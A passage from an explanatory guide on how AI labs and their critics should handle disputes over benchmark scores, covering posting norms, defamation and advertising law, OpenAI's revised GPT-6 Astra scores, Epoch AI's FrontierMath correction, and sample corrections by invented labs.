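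If the lab has replied, the post should quote its answer in full or link to it. If the critic didn't contact the lab, the post should say so and explain why. The post should ask for a specific correction, since a lab can't act on a general demand for honesty. The critic should promise to amend the post if it proves wrong, and say where the amendment will appear. On X, where most people will never see a later reply, this may mean deleting the original and posting a corrected version that explains the change.

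### Personal and company accounts

Weil announced the Erdős results on his own account, but the headlines in Sherwood News and Bloomberg attributed the claim to OpenAI. For someone that senior, writing "views my own" makes no practical difference. A junior engineer is more likely to be seen as speaking only for themselves, though Boris Power's posts about Grok 3 also became a quarrel between two companies.

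The choice between a personal and a company account can reasonably depend on where the evidence came from. An employee who notices something on a public page can post about it from a personal account. If the evidence comes from the employer's computers, the company should publish it under its own name, because it holds the logs and can still answer questions after the employee has left.

Chief executives should usually let someone else criticise a rival's test results. When Anthropic ran an ad around the 2026 Super Bowl mocking OpenAI's plans to put ads in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "dishonest" in a long post. Axios' *AI infighting hits a boiling point* describes this and several other feuds, and cites the view of free-market enthusiasts that such attacks are healthy competition. Competition does give companies a reason to look for each other's mistakes, but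 a reader who has watched executives trade insults for months is likely to take a complaint about a benchmark as another insult.

Employers also influence what their staff post. In the United States, the constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, but a private company can usually discipline an employee for a post about its business. Exceptions include staff who discuss their pay and working conditions, and some whistleblowers. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy. It did so only after journalists revealed highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses, which stop people from criticising the company.

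Such clauses make competitors' complaints even more one-sided, because employees may criticise rivals' charts but not their employer's. A fair staff policy would apply the same rules to criticism of either. The employer could require a colleague to check any rerun before someone posts it, and ask critics to say whether the employer reviewed or requested the post.

### How these disputes go wrong

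The most common reply to a competitor's criticism is a counter-accusation. When xAI was criticised for its Grok 3 chart, its co-founder replied that OpenAI had used the same method. Such a reply may be true, but it doesn't correct the chart. The critic can concede any valid point, correct its own error, and repeat the original request once.

A pile-on starts when the critic's colleagues repeat the accusation. Twenty posts from one company contain no more evidence than the first, and they look like a campaign. People from other companies can make it worse. The DeepMind researcher who amplified Paruchuri's complaint worked for a company that also sells document-reading models. But a small developer like Paruchuri may need help from someone with a large audience, because Mistral's launch will reach far more people than his reply. Someone who passes on a complaint can help without starting a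 pile-on if they link to the evidence, say whether they have checked it, and disclose their employer.

Critics who know they can't prove a bad motive sometimes hint at one. Marks wrote of xAI's tests, "One wonders what evals they ran, whether they were done properly". These were fair questions about a company that had published nothing, but the phrasing suggests that the answer is embarrassing. Marks could have requested the same information by writing "Please publish which tests you ran and the results".

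The last problem is one-sided criticism, which becomes visible only over time. An employee who has posted ten accurate complaints about rivals and none about their own company probably hasn't been checking their own company's charts. Every large lab has drawn such complaints. In July 2026, for instance, critics faulted Anthropic's chart for Claude Opus 5, and an Anthropic employee who objects to another lab's chart should expect people to bring that up.

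### Legal risk to the critic

A careless post can expose its author and their employer to a lawsuit, though few arguments about benchmarks reach a court. The rules depend on the country and on who is speaking, so what follows is only an outline.

In the United States, defamation requires a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation, and companies can sue for it. Opinions are safer, but adding "I think" doesn't turn an accusation into an opinion. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court explained that an opinion can still imply facts that can be proved false. "I think they faked the score" suggests that the critic knows something about how the lab produced it. "This chart is misleading because it leaves out the second model's score" states all the facts behind the judgement, and courts normally protect such opinions if those facts are true.

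A public figure suing for defamation must show that the critic knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it, a rule that began with *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). A famous lab would probably count as a public figure in a dispute about its main product. A twenty-person start-up might not, and it could then need to show only that the critic was careless.

The Supreme Court applied this rule to a product test in *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984). *Consumer Reports* had written that the sound of instruments through Bose loudspeakers tended to wander "about the room", but the trial judge found that it moved along the wall between the speakers. The Court ruled for the magazine because an inaccurate description didn't show that the reviewer had lied. An AI critic who makes an honest mistake about a famous lab's test harness should have similar protection. The critic is in a weaker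 position if a colleague had sent a warning such as "I don't trust this rerun", because the lab's lawyers can demand the message.

Competitors have less legal protection than other critics in some respects. California lets people who speak on public issues ask a court to dismiss a weak lawsuit early and make the other side pay their legal costs, but this doesn't cover sellers who make factual claims about a competitor's products to promote their own. If a company's criticism amounts to advertising, the rival can also sue the critic's employer under the Lanham Act, the false-advertising law, without showing that the employer knew the claim was false. An employee's post is more likely to count as advertising if the company wrote, approved or promoted it. Under Federal Trade Commission guidance, employees who praise their employer's products online should also disclose where they work.

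Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act usually protects people in the United States who repost someone else's accusation, but it doesn't cover any comment they add.

The European Union has no common defamation law, but the European Convention on Human Rights binds all its members. In *Lingens v. Austria* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights distinguished facts from value judgements, which nobody can prove. Later cases require a value judgement to have some factual basis. National rules for businesses can be stricter than American ones. In Germany, a company that makes a damaging factual claim about a competitor's product generally has to prove it. In France, where Mistral is based, even true information can be unlawful if it discredits another company's product. France's highest civil court held in January 2019 that publishing such information is lawful only if it concerns a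 matter of general interest, has a sufficient factual basis and is expressed with some restraint.

The EU's 2006 directive on comparative advertising also applies when a company compares its product with a competitor's to win customers. The comparison must be objective and must not mislead, denigrate the competitor, or rely on features nobody can verify. In *Lidl Belgium v. Colruyt* (2006), a dispute about supermarket prices, the EU's Court of Justice held that an advertisement that doesn't list the details behind a comparison must tell people where to find them. For an AI lab, that would mean linking to the settings and results. The lab may also have to produce evidence for its figures at short notice, so it should have the logs ready before it posts.

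### A careless accusation, rewritten

Suppose that Corvane, the invented lab that reported 81.0% for its model Tern 2, never answers the private notice from its rival Larch. On 16 March an angry Larch engineer drafts this:

> Corvane FAKED Tern 2's coding score. The real number is 76, not 81. They needed a win before their next funding round and figured nobody would check. What else are they lying about?

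The engineer has no evidence about what Corvane's staff knew, so "faked" and "lying" are the most dangerous words legally and the easiest for Corvane to deny. The remark about funding is a guess. "The real number" treats Larch's average as the truth, and the post doesn't mention that the writer works for Larch. It also gives Corvane nothing to correct. Larch could publish this instead:

> Corvane reports 81.0% for Tern 2 on a 500-task coding benchmark, with one attempt per task. We work for Larch, which sells a competing model. We ran the same checkpoint six times with Corvane's published settings and got 76.2% on average (range 74.6% to 78.0%). We don't know what caused the difference. If we count a task as solved when either of two runs solves it, we get 80.8%, so Corvane may have allowed two attempts. We asked Corvane on 9 March and have had no reply. We would like it to state how many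 attempts it allowed, or publish its results for each task. Our own launch table in October also left out the number of attempts in one row, which we corrected yesterday with a note. Our settings and logs are at the link, with the test questions removed. If Corvane replies, we will add its reply here. If we are wrong, we will say so at the top of this page and in a new post.

Larch can post the first paragraph by itself on X, with a link to the rest. It can prove every factual statement in that paragraph from Corvane's page and Larch's own records. If Corvane then produces logs showing that it scored 81.0% with one attempt, Larch can add them to its own page without retracting an accusation.

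## How an accused lab should answer and correct the record

Unlike its critic, a lab accused of misreporting can look up how it got the number. Corvane, the invented lab that never replied to its rival Larch, could have answered the question about attempts by opening a file.

### From the complaint to the correction

The lab should acknowledge a complaint within one working day, even if it has no findings yet. Its reply should give a date for the next answer and name one person to handle the complaint. That person must be able to question whoever ran the test. At OpenAI, Forlini reports, separate research teams calculate the scores and a central team publishes them, so the employee who edits the page may not know where a number came from.

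The lab should then try to reproduce the score, starting with the saved outputs from the original test, because a new run can't show what went wrong in the old one.

| What the lab finds | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Regrading the saved outputs gives a different score | Someone made a mistake in grading or copying |
| The score is right, but the settings differ from the footnote | The description is wrong |
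| The score and settings are right, but new runs score lower | The lab was lucky, picked its best run, or has since changed the model |

If this takes more than two or three days, the lab should mark the score as under review and publish what it knows so far. One sentence is enough: "A competitor has questioned this score, and we will report by Friday which run it came from."

Once the lab knows the correct score, it should change the number everywhere it appears, including charts, translations and employees' posts. It should keep the old number readable next to the new one, with the date of the correction and the cause of the error. The account that announced the score should also announce the correction, because its followers saw the mistake.

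If the correction affects a rival's score, the lab should tell the rival before changing the page, so that the rival can check the new figure. It should also tell any company that has copied the old figure, which could otherwise stay in that company's table long after the lab has corrected its own.

Scientists who report their own errors seem to lose less standing than those whose errors are found by others. A lab may prefer to edit the page quietly, since a correction draws attention to the mistake, but web archives make a quiet edit easy to detect.

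### OpenAI's changes to the Astra scores

OpenAI first published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. US Eastern time on 3 September 2026. Forlini compared copies of the page in an internet archive and found that scores on five tests had changed by 5.20 p.m. Some then changed again:

| Model and test | First copy | Changed to | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83%, then 87.8% |
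| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra, hallucinations (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucinations (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5%, with a footnote |
| GPT-6 Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
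| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

The last column draws on Forlini's 4 September article and what appears to be a later copy of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. That copy has no note that any score had changed.

The largest change was to Anthropic's score on FrontierMath, and it involved very few problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, this hardest part of the benchmark has 43 problems. Two of them are public, and Epoch's scores normally cover only the private ones, which leaves 41. OpenAI doesn't state how many problems each model solved, but simple arithmetic gives a good match for Fable 5.1's three scores:

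- 36/41 = 87.8%
- 32/41 = 78.0%
- 34/41 = 82.9%

So the ten-point fall was four problems. Astra's 97.6% fits 40 of 41, which means that its lead over Fable 5.1 went from four problems to eight, then six, then back to four. A total of 43 doesn't work, because 37 solved would be 86.0% and 38 would be 88.4%. (One figure is slightly off. OpenAI prints 83.0% for Sol, and 34 of 41 is 82.9%. Somebody may have rounded it to 83 and added the zero later.)

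OpenAI told Fortune that most scores vary by a few percentage points with the exact checkpoint, harness and run. It said it had "made fixes" so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available models perform. On this test one problem is worth 2.4 points, so a few points would be one or two problems. Chance can occasionally produce a gap of four problems. If Fable 5.1 solved ten of the problems half the time and got the same result every time on the rest, two runs would differ by four or more problems about 12% of the time. But chance wouldn't explain why OpenAI replaced one result with another, or why it changed its mind twice.

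Readers also can't tell who measured the 78%. Forlini writes that companies usually take rivals' scores from public leaderboards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 has no section on FrontierMath, so OpenAI probably didn't copy the number from there. OpenAI explains in footnotes that it ran the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, and that the OSWorld 2.0 team ran them on that benchmark. The footnotes give no source for Anthropic's FrontierMath scores.

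OpenAI's post also has conflicting scores for the older Claude Fable 5 on the same test. The Japanese version gives 90.2%, or 37 problems, while the English copy gives 87.8%. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Epoch measured 88%, which fits the English figure. The two copies may come from different days, but without a dated correction a reader who finds both can't tell which is current.

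The change in Astra's hallucination rate is harder to interpret. Anka Reuel, the first author of *Evaluation Cards*, and Mike Hardy, also at Stanford, complained to Fortune that OpenAI's system card has "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items. The drop from 4.2% to 2% would be about two answers if there were 100 items, but 110 answers if there were 5,000, too many to attribute to chance.

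An outside test doesn't settle the matter. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured hallucination rates of 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol on its benchmark of factual knowledge, whereas OpenAI's test seems to count a model's misleading claims about its own abilities. OpenAI's post offers a better clue, since it describes Astra as three times less likely than Sol to misstate what it can do. If this refers to the same OpenAI test, it fits the original 4.2% and 12.2%, but 2% and 9.4% would make Astra almost five times less likely.

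OpenAI did explain one of the changes, though not consistently. Its version of ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit 20 recent flaws in the Chrome browser, and Sol's score rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, or from about one flaw to a little over two. OpenAI told Fortune that it might restore the 5.5%, because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. But a footnote it added later calls the 5.5% "an artifact" of a 300-turn limit that customers using the highest setting wouldn't face. The two explanations differ on which score looks unrepresentative. Still, the footnote gives both scores and a reason for the gap, which is more than OpenAI gave readers for any other change.

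Reuel and Hardy thought OpenAI might be rerunning tests under different conditions to get higher scores, which they said is quick to do and good for marketing. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on benchmarks at the AI data company Snorkel AI, was less surprised. He said the checkpoint, settings and grading usually keep changing in the last days before a launch. He proposed that companies report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. The two explanations could apply to different rows in the same table, and a short note on each row would have let readers see which one applied.

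The archived copies show that OpenAI made unannounced edits, but they don't establish its intent. The first changes made Astra look better on three tests (FrontierMath, hallucinations and coding) and reduced its lead on two (HealthBench Professional and ExploitBench), although The Next Web thought the changes mostly favoured Astra. OpenAI reversed the two largest changes in Astra's favour, but it may have done so because a reporter was asking questions, so the reversals aren't strong evidence of innocence.

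A lab that can't explain something should say so the first time. OpenAI made itself harder to believe by changing its explanation of a separate problem. It had withdrawn the post soon after publishing it and put it back later that afternoon. It first blamed a bug in its publishing system, then an internet outage, and finally said that it couldn't disclose the reason but that the scores had nothing to do with it. That last explanation may be true.

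OpenAI had also sent journalists a draft before publication that listed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 98.6%. The published score was more than a percentage point higher. OpenAI called such adjustments normal, and it was right that a draft needs no public correction. The company only needs to tell the people who received the draft that the score had changed.

### Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath

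Three months earlier, Epoch AI had made a much larger revision to FrontierMath itself, which it announced in advance. In an 11 May notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, it warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It said it believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores once people had checked the flagged problems.

Epoch released the corrected version on 12 June. Its dated change log lists 123 problems corrected and five removed in the lower tiers, and 12 corrected and seven removed in Tier 4. In total, 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%, were corrected or removed. Epoch also kept the first version available so that anyone who finds an old score can check which test it refers to.

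Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a digital agency's account of the change, reports that all scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly the same. The errors may have been so hard to notice because a wrong answer key marks correct solutions as wrong for every model, which left the order of the models looking plausible.

Epoch AI deserves less credit for its earlier checks. It had estimated from a second review of a random sample that about one problem in 20 needed correcting. The true share was at least eight times that, and labs had been advertising scores on the faulty test since late 2024. A lab that finds an error in its own results can just as easily underestimate the extent of the problem, so it should explain how it looked for other errors.

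Epoch also had an easier job than OpenAI, because it doesn't sell a model and its correction raised everybody's scores. When a lab has to lower its own score after a launch, customers may already have paid for the model based on the higher one. But a lab could cheaply copy Epoch's methods, including its error bounty, which rewards people for reporting faulty problems.

### What to write in a change log

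Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 opens with a change log, whose first entries date from two days after publication. On 25 June Anthropic admitted that it had "mistakenly described a grading change" on BenchCAD, a computer-aided design test. The runs behind its published scores hadn't included that change. The same day, it corrected its summary of the model's alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. That edit makes the model look safer, and critics could have attacked Anthropic for making it without disclosure. The log entry lets them check the correction against the later section.

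Other entries are less useful. One mentions only "a minor error" in a chart's description, so readers have to compare two versions of a document more than 300 pages long to learn what it was. Anthropic also doesn't say who noticed the mistakes. Naming the person who reported an error gives them credit and shows others that reporting works, though the lab should ask first.

Suppose that Corvane finally checks its records after Larch's public post, and finds that Larch had guessed correctly. It could publish this entry at the top of its launch page:

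> **Correction, 18 March 2027, 14:00 UTC.** On 4 March we published a score of 81.0% for Tern 2 on a 500-task coding benchmark, which we described in a footnote as "one attempt per task". The footnote was wrong, because our grading script counted a task as solved if either of two attempts solved it. With one attempt per task, Tern 2 scores 76.4% (the average of five runs, which ranged from 75.0% to 77.8%). Larch, a competitor, reported the error on 9 March, and we should have replied then. We had ranked Tern 2 above Larch's model, which scored 78.2% with one attempt. The two scores are too close to show which model is better, so we have withdrawn our claim to first place. We told Larch this morning. We used the same script for one other row and have corrected it below. The old page, the results for each task and a contact address are at the link.

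Corvane has to withdraw the headline claim that relied on the old number, because correcting only the table fixes very little. It doesn't have to call itself dishonest or describe its commitment to accuracy.

### Answering a false accusation

A lab should at first handle a false accusation the same way as a true one, since it can't know which it is until it has checked. If the score holds up, the lab's best reply is to explain how an honest critic could have got a different result.

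Two testers could easily have reported different scores for Claude Fable 5, for example, without either doing anything wrong. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says the model refused to answer when its safety filters flagged a question sent through Anthropic's API. A tester could count the refusal as a failure or send the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded such a switch on about 8% of its tasks. On a 500-task test, that would be 40 tasks, and if the older model solved half of them, the two methods would give scores 4 points apart.

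The reply should address each charge separately. Arena answered its critics claim by claim, whereas Meta's denial that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions did not address how it had chosen its results.

A lab should also concede whatever is true in a mostly unfair complaint. After people criticised Epoch AI for not disclosing that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, it replied in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that its contract had required OpenAI's permission before it could name the company publicly. That point alone would have sounded like an excuse, but Epoch also volunteered that the contract had never stopped it from telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, and that it should have been more open with them.

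The critic's employer and motives don't belong in the reply. Readers already know that a competitor benefits from the complaint, and a lab that dwells on that benefit seems to have no better answer. Threatening to sue a critic over an honest mistake is worse, because the next person who finds a real error may keep quiet or go straight to the press.

Suppose instead that Corvane's 81.0% was right. It could then reply to Larch's post like this:

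> Larch measured 76.2% for Tern 2 and asked whether our 81.0% used two attempts. It used one. Larch's logs show that its system stopped each task after ten minutes. We allow thirty, but our page didn't mention this, so Larch couldn't have known. When we use a ten-minute limit, we get 76.6%. We have added the limit to our page with a dated note and published our results for every task. We have asked Larch to add this explanation to its post, and we thank it for sharing its logs.

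Corvane can reproduce both its own number and Larch's, so readers don't have to choose which company to believe. Larch can add the explanation while admitting only that it trusted an incomplete footnote.
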